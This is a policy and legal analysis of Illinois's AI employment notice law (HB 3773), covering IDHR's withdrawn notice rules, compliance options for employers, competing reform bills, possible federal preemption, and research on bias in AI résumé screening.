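Suppose a bicycle shop with ten employees advertises for a mechanic and receives 60 résumés. The owner pastes them into a chatbot, asks for a three-line summary of each, and uses the summaries to pick five people to interview. The Act covers employers of this size.

Under the proposed rules, the owner would have had to give notice even though she made the choice herself, because the summaries influenced it. The rules gave "summarize resumes submitted by applicants" as an example of a purpose a notice might state. She would have put the six items in the job advertisement. She would also have posted them on the staff noticeboard, in the handbook if the shop had one, and on its website if it usually posted notices there, with a link from the homepage. If several of the mechanics mainly spoke Spanish, she would have needed a Spanish version.

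Read literally, the rules would also have required her to notify the ten current employees every year about a tool she used only on outsiders. She would have had to keep the notices and a record of the chatbot's use for three years. If she had used the chatbot only to design the advertisement, she would not have had to notify anyone.

The statute alone requires much less. A line in the job advertisement such as "We use an AI chatbot to summarize applications when we choose whom to interview" would probably satisfy it, if applicants see the line before they apply.

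### How the rules changed after the first draft

IDHR had shown an earlier version to business representatives at a stakeholder meeting in late 2025. That draft, the Illinois Department of Human Rights' *Procedures of the Department of Human Rights*, already had the same definition of covered employment decisions, the same timetable and the same four channels. The main differences were these:

| Subject | Draft of late 2025 | Proposal of May 15, 2026 |
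|---|---|---|
| Record keeping | Four years | Three years |
| Notice to unions | None | Required where a union represents the employees |
| Trade secrets | No protection | Employer need not disclose them |
| "Merely incidental" uses | No exemption | Exempt |
| Productivity monitoring and task assignment | Not among the examples | Among the examples |
| Text of subdivision (L) | Notice had to quote it | Notice need not quote it |

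Workforce Bulletin's *Illinois Proposed Notice Rules for Complying with Workplace AI Anti-Discrimination Law* also identified the union notice and the trade-secret protection as additions. Most of the other changes made compliance easier. The 2025 draft required a contact who "can answer questions about the system", which a shop owner using another company's chatbot might struggle to provide. By May, the contact only had to be someone workers could direct questions to. The provision for businesses without a website was also new.

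The two new examples probably mattered less than they seem to, because the 2025 list was not exhaustive and the draft already covered discipline and the terms of employment. An employer that disciplined workers based on AI scores would have had to notify them under either version.

The two versions also explain why later advice on the retention period conflicts. Bright Defense's *Illinois AI Hiring Law Takes Effect Without Final Employer Rules* (2026) notes that some law firms say four years and others three, and treats the period as unsettled. The four-year figure comes from the 2025 version and the three-year figure from the 2026 version, neither of which is law.

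### Objections and costs

At the stakeholder meeting, NFIB's state director, Noah Finley, argued that the draft imposed unreasonable burdens on small businesses and took too little account of their constraints. Cindy Neal of the staffing company Express Employment Professionals, who chairs NFIB's leadership council in Illinois, described practical problems from her own work. NFIB did not publish a list of the clauses it opposed, so it is hard to tell how far the May revisions addressed its objections. No union or civil rights group seems to have published comments on the rules. Unions' new right to receive notice suggests that somebody asked for it, but IDHR did not explain the change.

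In its filing with the May proposal, IDHR acknowledged that the rules would affect every small business in Illinois. It called the administrative costs "unknown" but did not expect them to be substantial, and it estimated that the economic effect would be neutral, citing no studies.

For the bicycle shop, this estimate seems about right, since the owner would have had to write one page and put it in a few places. It is less convincing for an employer with a dozen hiring and scheduling products, some of which acquired AI features after the employer bought them. That employer would first have to find out which products used AI and then get the details from the vendors. Bright Defense, which sells compliance services, argues that this inventory would cost more than the notice.

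IDHR also described its rules as the "least intrusive" way to carry out the legislature's intent. But the statute requires notice to the employee and does not mention posters, handbooks or homepage links, so a rule that let employers choose one effective channel would have been less intrusive.

### The withdrawal

On June 2, 2026, 18 days after publication, IDHR withdrew the rules and postponed the hearing planned for June 10. The law firm Ogletree Deakins (2026) called the move a surprise and quoted IDHR as saying the postponement was necessary "to allow for continued collaboration with other state agencies". IDHR did not name the agencies or the issues. One guess is that some agencies may have been worried about their own hiring software, since state agencies are also employers under the Act.

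It is unclear whether the Illinois Department of Human Rights (IDHR) has abandoned its proposed rules or only paused them. Seyfarth Shaw's *Illinois Department of Human Rights Temporarily Withdraws Proposed Rules* (2026) describes a temporary withdrawal and a canceled hearing, while IDHR's announcement called the hearing "temporarily postponed". The comment period was due to end on June 29. According to Kilpatrick's *Illinois Department of Human Rights Issues Proposed Rules on AI Notice Requirements* (2026), updated on June 10, IDHR was still accepting comments.

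Bright Defense reported on August 22, 2026 that IDHR had published no new timetable for the rules, which is the latest dated confirmation of their status. No later proposal was known as of early December. In September, Governor Pritzker set up a group within state government to explore further AI regulation, according to CBS News' *Illinois Governor JB Pritzker establishes AI cabinet amid calls for greater regulation* (2026). IDHR might wait for that group, though neither has announced plans to do so.

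If IDHR treats the May proposal as withdrawn, it must publish a new one and accept comments for at least 45 days. It then sends the text to the Joint Committee on Administrative Rules (JCAR), which normally has up to 45 days to review it, so the process would take about three months if nothing went wrong. JCAR does not have to vote for a rule, although the Illinois State Association of Counties' *Navigating the Future of Fair Hiring* (2026) describes its review as approval. The committee can let the rule proceed, object, recommend changes, or block adoption by a three-fifths vote. Blocking a rule takes eight of its 12 legislators, who are divided equally between the two parties, so neither party could do it alone.

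If the May proposal is only paused, IDHR would have until May 15, 2027 to adopt it, because Illinois agencies must adopt a rule within a year of first publishing it.

### What employers owe now

The notice duty has applied since January 1, 2026, with or without rules. Seyfarth Shaw and Kilpatrick both told employers in June that the withdrawal did not suspend it. Paragraph (2) makes the failure to give notice a violation in its own right and does not add "as provided by rule". An employer that has given no notice at all could argue that the legislature left the circumstances requiring notice to IDHR, so no circumstance requires it until IDHR acts, but that employer is in a weak position.

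An employer that has given some notice is much safer than one that has given none, because the law does not specify a form. An employer violates the law if it fails to notify an employee that it "is using" AI. Because the phrase is in the present tense, a notice that arrives after the decision is probably too late. The notice must also go "to an employee", so a clause deep in a handbook that employees don't read is a poor choice. A short written statement that reaches each worker or applicant beforehand and lists the decisions in which the employer uses AI is probably enough. It should cover general-purpose chatbots as well as specialized hiring software. Burke Warren names ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini and Grok as tools that require notice when employers use them in employment decisions.

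Subdivision (L) does not currently require employers to give notice every year, display a poster, provide a homepage link, name the developer or notify a union. A union contract or labor law may still require bargaining over new technology, and employers' duties under the Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act still apply.

Bright Defense recommends that employers issue interim notices containing everything the withdrawn rules listed. Such a notice would almost certainly satisfy the statute, but the employer might have to redo it if IDHR's next version differs. The one-line notice makes more sense for the bicycle shop. A large employer has more reason to gather the vendor details now, because collecting them would take months and the two drafts required nearly the same details.

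## Whether the law is adequate, excessive or open to federal challenge

Opinion on HB 3773 as a whole divides four ways. Supporters think civil rights law plus a notice requirement is the right way to regulate AI in employment. Lawyers who advise employers complain that the law is broad and vague. Unions and some legislators want audits and human review. The Trump administration and some free-market groups think states should not write their own AI rules. Much of this debate has been about other bills, and some of the arguments apply poorly to HB 3773.

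### The case for civil rights law plus notice

After President Trump signed an order against state AI regulation in December 2025, State Representative Daniel Didech, who has sponsored several AI bills, argued that Illinois's guardrails respond to "real and documented" harms. IPM Newsroom reported his defense in *Illinois leaders ‘won’t back down’ following Trump’s order limiting AI regulation*, which describes HB 3773 among the state's AI laws. Governor Pritzker made a similar case in July 2026, when he signed a law on the safety of the largest AI models. He said Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation" but were unwilling (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*).

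Both men were defending state action in general. The best argument for this particular law is that the Illinois Human Rights Act already had an investigating agency, a commission and a list of remedies, so the legislature only had to add a short subdivision. A ban on discriminatory effects also remains useful as technology changes, because it holds the employer responsible for results whether the tool is a 2019 video scorer or a 2026 chatbot. The ban's weakness is that it works only after someone has suffered harm and complained.

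### Too broad and too vague

Byte Back warned in 2024 that compliance "may prove complex" even though the amendment is brief, partly because its definition of AI has no exemptions. The National Law Review noted that the law does not "prescribe affirmative steps employers must take" to prevent discriminatory outcomes. More than two years after the signing, IDHR still has no rules in force that specify such steps.

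These are warnings to clients, and neither calls for repeal. The National Federation of Independent Business has been more openly critical, but it objected to IDHR's draft notice rules.

The complaint that the law lacks specific steps for preventing discrimination is a good one, though it is a reason for more regulation. Requiring an annual bias test would cost employers money, but it would also give them a clear step to follow. Under subdivision (L), an employer that tests its tool every year gets no formal credit for doing so. The withdrawn notice rules would not have helped, because they didn't specify how to prevent discrimination.

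The law's vagueness matters least to the smallest employers. A shop that picks five people from 60 résumés has too few applicants for anyone to show a statistical pattern. A company that screens thousands of people a year produces enough data that someone can use it to prove a case against the company, which has no official guidance on how large a gap between groups is too large.

### Too weak without audits and human review

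Abdelnasser Rashid, who presented HB 3773 on the House floor in 2024, proposed a much stricter bill in February 2026: HB 4980, the Meaningful Human Control of Artificial Intelligence Act. Without it, he argued, AI could decide who gets hired or fired "without any notice or recourse", according to Illinois House Democrats (2026). That overstates the gap, since subdivision (L) already applies to public employers and gives their workers notice and a legal claim. HB 4980 would add checks before the harm occurs.

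| | Subdivision (L) | HB 4980 |
|---|---|---|
| Employers covered | Nearly all, public and private | Public employers and their contractors |
| Testing | None required | Impact assessment at the start, at least every two years, and before material changes |
| If a test finds bias | No specific duty | Stop using the AI function until the problem is fixed |
| Human review | None required | "Meaningful and continuing" |
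| Unions | No role | Employer must negotiate before deploying a system |
| Enforcement | IDHR, then the Commission or a court | Department of Labor and private lawsuits |

Tim Drea, president of the state's labor federation, the Illinois AFL-CIO, said the bill guarantees that "a human being, not a black box" is responsible for decisions about people's livelihoods. Roberta Lynch, who leads the largest union of state workers, AFSCME Council 31, called it "a strong first step".

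The bill's supporters describe it inconsistently. The House Democrats' release says it would ban automated systems outright in public-sector hiring, firing and discipline, but also that it would require human control over systems that affect employment. The official synopsis in the Illinois General Assembly's *Human Control of AI Act* (2026), which is probably the better guide, mentions only a ban on use without human review.

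HB 4980 passed the House Labor & Commerce Committee 18–9 on March 19, 2026. The same committee had approved HB 3773 with no votes against. HB 4980 never reached a final House vote and went back to the Rules Committee on April 17. It could in principle be revived before the current General Assembly ends in January 2027.

Human review may achieve less than the unions hope. Wilson, Sim, Gueorguieva and colleagues (*No Thoughts Just AI*, 2025) asked 528 people to choose among job candidates for 16 occupations with the help of a simulated AI. Without AI, or with an unbiased one, participants picked candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favored one race, they favored it too, in up to 90% of cases. The participants had no real job to fill, so working recruiters might be more careful. But a reviewer who sees the AI's recommendation first is a weak safeguard, and requiring testing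 would probably do more than requiring only human approval.

A second bill, SB 3364, would have widened the law by requiring notice of AI use in real estate transactions, loan and credit card applications, and admission to public accommodations such as shops and restaurants. Half of the original HB 3773 dealt with credit, but the Senate removed that half. Senator Rachel Ventura was the only sponsor of SB 3364. Her rewrite of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 3364* (2026), would have moved the definitions of AI out of the employment article so that they applied to the whole Act. The bill missed its last deadline on May 22, and LegiScan's *IL SB3364* (2026) lists it as dead in committee.

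### Colorado and California

Colorado, long the example of a stricter law, has moved toward the Illinois model. *Just months after Trump warned states not to regulate AI* (Levy, 2026) reported that in May 2026 Colorado replaced its 2024 act with a weaker one, which requires companies to tell people when AI influences decisions about them in areas such as employment and housing. The new disclosure rules take effect on January 1, 2027, according to PPC Land. In California, regulations in force since October 2025 apply the state's employment discrimination law to automated decision systems. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broad employer notice bill that month, Ogletree Deakins noted, though California privacy regulations will require many larger businesses to give some notice from 2027. A California bill to stop employers from relying solely on AI to fire or discipline workers was still before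 the legislature in June 2026.

### The case against state AI rules

Spence Purnell and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argue that AI is an interstate business that cannot work well under "fifty different state regulatory regimes". In *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026), they write that developers cannot build a separate model for each state, so the strictest large state ends up setting the rule for everyone. They expect this to raise costs, hurt startups and weaken the United States in its competition with China.

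The argument is stronger against laws that regulate how companies build models than against HB 3773, which doesn't require developers to change anything. An employer can comply by choosing another tool, changing how it uses the one it has, or leaving AI out of its Illinois hiring. Purnell and Thierer also accept that states should enforce "generally applicable laws against fraud and consumer harm". The Illinois Human Rights Act is a generally applicable law, although its subdivision (L) singles out AI. Employers that hire in many states face a patchwork of notice rules, but they already deal with different state rules on wages, leave and background checks.

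#### What the federal government has done

On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which calls for a "minimally burdensome" national policy on AI. An executive order cannot repeal a state law. As Alston & Bird's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Aiming to Curb State AI Regulation* (2025) explains, this one works indirectly:

- The Justice Department must set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws.
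- The Commerce Department must list "onerous" state laws and tie broadband funding to them.
- Other agencies must consider withholding discretionary grants.
- The Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) must look for ways to override state laws with federal standards.

The order names only Colorado's AI Act, according to the law firm Baker Botts. Alston & Bird thought that HB 3773 "may also be in the crosshairs" because it too bans algorithmic discrimination. In March 2026, an analyst quoted by S&P Global named another Illinois law, the Biometric Information Privacy Act, as one of the most likely targets. Being on the Commerce Department's list would not invalidate HB 3773, but it could cost Illinois money.

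Levy reported that by mid-June the White House had given no sign that it had sued a state over an AI law or withheld funds. But in August the Justice Department backed a challenge by Elon Musk's xAI to Minnesota's ban on AI tools that create fake nude images, according to *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026). Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* described a court fight over Colorado's law in October, but neither dispute concerns HB 3773.

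#### The FTC's theory

The most developed federal argument against laws like HB 3773 comes from a policy statement that the FTC proposed in July 2026. It relies on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. The reasoning has four steps:

1. AI companies lead users to expect that their systems aim for accurate and useful answers.
2. A company that secretly steers its system toward some other goal deceives those users and violates Section 5.
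3. A wish to comply with state law is no excuse.
4. A state law that requires such steering therefore conflicts with federal law and is "impliedly preempted", meaning that federal law overrides it even though Congress never said so.

The FTC's announcement (2026) uses Colorado as its example and does not mention Illinois, but its theory might apply to Illinois too. Suppose a vendor sells résumé-scoring software as a way to find the best candidates. The vendor worries that its customers will face claims under subdivision (L), so without telling them, it changes the scores to make every group pass at a similar rate. In the FTC's view, the vendor has deceived the employers that bought the software.

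But subdivision (L) doesn't require the vendor to make this change or to hide it, and the vendor could tell its customers about it. Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption of State AI Laws* (2026) makes the same point about state anti-discrimination safeguards generally, which "arguably can coexist with truthful disclosures to users". The firm says the FTC would likely answer that state liability pushes developers toward changes that are hard to disclose fully, which makes the state law an obstacle to the federal one.

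The strength of that answer depends partly on what "discrimination" means in subdivision (L). If employers can defend an accurate, job-related tool as a business necessity, the law doesn't require them to make it less accurate. If unequal results alone are illegal, an employer may have to change or abandon an accurate tool, which is much closer to what the FTC objects to. Illinois therefore has a reason to argue in court for the ordinary disparate impact reading, which allows the business necessity defense.

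The FTC's proposed policy statement has critics on several sides. The digital rights group EFF (2026) told the FTC that it "cannot preempt state AI laws that Congress has not displaced". The privacy group EPIC (2026) called the statement an attempt "to circumvent the legislative process". R Street, which shares the FTC's dislike of state AI laws, objected to federal policing of AI output. Even if finalized, the statement would only express the agency's view, and a court would not have to follow it.

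#### How a lawsuit against HB 3773 might go

According to the legal think tank LawAI, the order's task force has two main theories for challenging a state law. It could argue that existing federal regulations preempt the law, or that the law violates the dormant commerce clause, a constitutional doctrine that stops states from discriminating against interstate commerce or burdening it excessively.

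Neither looks promising against HB 3773. Title VII expressly leaves state discrimination laws in place unless they require or permit something that Title VII forbids. For instance, it forbids employers to adjust test scores by race, so it would preempt a state law that required such adjustments, but subdivision (L) does not require them.

The commerce argument is also weak. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, claimed that the federal government can override state AI laws because it has power over interstate commerce. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge replied that states regulate interstate commerce "all the time". He cited a 2023 Supreme Court decision that upheld California's rules on pork even though they affected farmers in other states (Capitol Fax, 2025). HB 3773 reaches less far than those rules, since it covers jobs in Illinois and treats local and out-of-state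 employers alike.

A third possible challenge is that the notice duty violates the First Amendment by forcing employers to speak. The order opposes state disclosure requirements, and Alston & Bird points to a federal appeals court that struck down California's demand for written assessments of online risks to children, which required companies to give opinions about sensitive content. A notice such as "We use AI to screen résumés" is a short statement of fact, and courts are usually much more tolerant of rules that require one.

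#### What Congress could do

Congress could override HB 3773. As of late October 2026, it had passed no comprehensive AI law, but members had drafted two relevant proposals.

Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on a House draft bill from Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte. The bill would block state laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. That wording probably would not cover HB 3773, which regulates employers' use of AI. Leading members of both parties criticized the draft harshly.

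The Senate draft is a bigger threat. Its main purpose is to impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but it would also override state AI laws, as Stan (2026) reported in September in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Whether that includes HB 3773 would depend on how the final text defines a state AI law and whether it exempts civil rights statutes.

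A federal law aimed only at AI statutes could still leave Illinois workers some protection. The Human Rights Act's general ban on employment discrimination doesn't mention AI, and neither does the disparate impact provision that the state added in 2026, so both could remain in place. The notice duty would disappear because no general provision covers it.

### Whether employers obey notice laws

The best evidence comes from New York City, where Local Law 144 has since July 2023 required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission a yearly bias audit, publish the results and notify candidates. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues, 2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 (about 5%) and notices from 13 (about 3%).

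These figures do not prove that the other employers broke the law. Some didn't use AI, and others may have decided that their tools fell outside the city's fairly narrow definition, a judgment outsiders cannot check. A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller is more damning. The city agency in charge had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. The agency had received only two complaints about automated hiring tools.

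Illinois defines AI more broadly than New York does, so its employers have fewer excuses for not disclosing their use of it. But Illinois also relies on complaints, and violations are harder to detect there because employers can give notice privately, whereas New York employers must post their audits publicly. Researchers therefore cannot tell whether an Illinois employer has given private notice or none at all. The state's older video interview law offers little guidance because it has no penalties and so has produced no useful enforcement record.

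### Whether hiring tools produce unequal results

In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, An, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025) had five AI models score about 361,000 résumés with randomly assigned names that suggested a race and gender. The models scored women higher than men with similar qualifications, and scored Black men lower than others. At a given cutoff, the differences could change a candidate's chance of being hired by about one to three percentage points.

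That effect is real but small for the purposes of a lawsuit. If a tool passed 50% of one group and 47% of another, the ratio would be 0.94, well above the four-fifths guideline. An employer would need about 2,100 applicants from each group for that gap to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Large companies have that many applicants, but most employers don't.

The study tested general-purpose models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer ones have since replaced, and did not test commercial screening products. Those products may be better, because their vendors test them, or worse, because some are trained on an employer's past hiring. The results therefore cannot establish how often tools used in Illinois discriminate, but they show that a model can treat equally qualified people differently without anyone intending it, which is the problem HB 3773 addresses.

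### What a rejected applicant can prove

A rejected applicant doesn't know how the tool scored anyone else. *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in California, shows how far a complainant can get without that information. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, said he had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring software and been turned down every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied, which suggested that no human had read the application.

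In July 2024, the judge let him pursue the claim that Workday was liable as an agent of the employers that used its software. In May 2025, she let him pursue his age discrimination claim on behalf of other applicants over 40 nationwide. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates, but they show that an applicant can start a case without the tool's pass rates and then demand them through the court process.

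An Illinois applicant would find it difficult to copy Mobley's strategy under subdivision (L), because Mobley sued a vendor and that provision names only employers. The applicant would have to file a charge against each employer and rely on IDHR to get the data. By then, the employer may have lawfully discarded it.

A federal proposal could make other evidence scarcer. The EEOC has required large employers to report the demographic makeup of their workforces for more than 60 years, and it now wants to end that requirement. Illinois Attorney General Kwame Raoul and 21 other attorneys general objected in August 2026. State agencies such as IDHR use the data to investigate discrimination claims, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Leads Coalition Opposing Trump Administration’s Proposal* (2026).

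Losing the reports would hurt AI cases less than it might seem. They count a company's employees, not its applicants, and don't show how a tool scored the applicants. They are most useful for identifying employers to investigate. If a company's warehouse staff is far whiter than the local workforce, it is reasonable to ask about its screening software, even if the figures alone cannot show that the software caused the disparity.

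HB 3773 is too new to judge by its court record. IDHR normally has 365 days to investigate a charge, so a charge filed on the day the law took effect could still be open in December 2026. Complainants can ask to go to court sooner, but courts rarely rule on the merits of a discrimination suit within a year.
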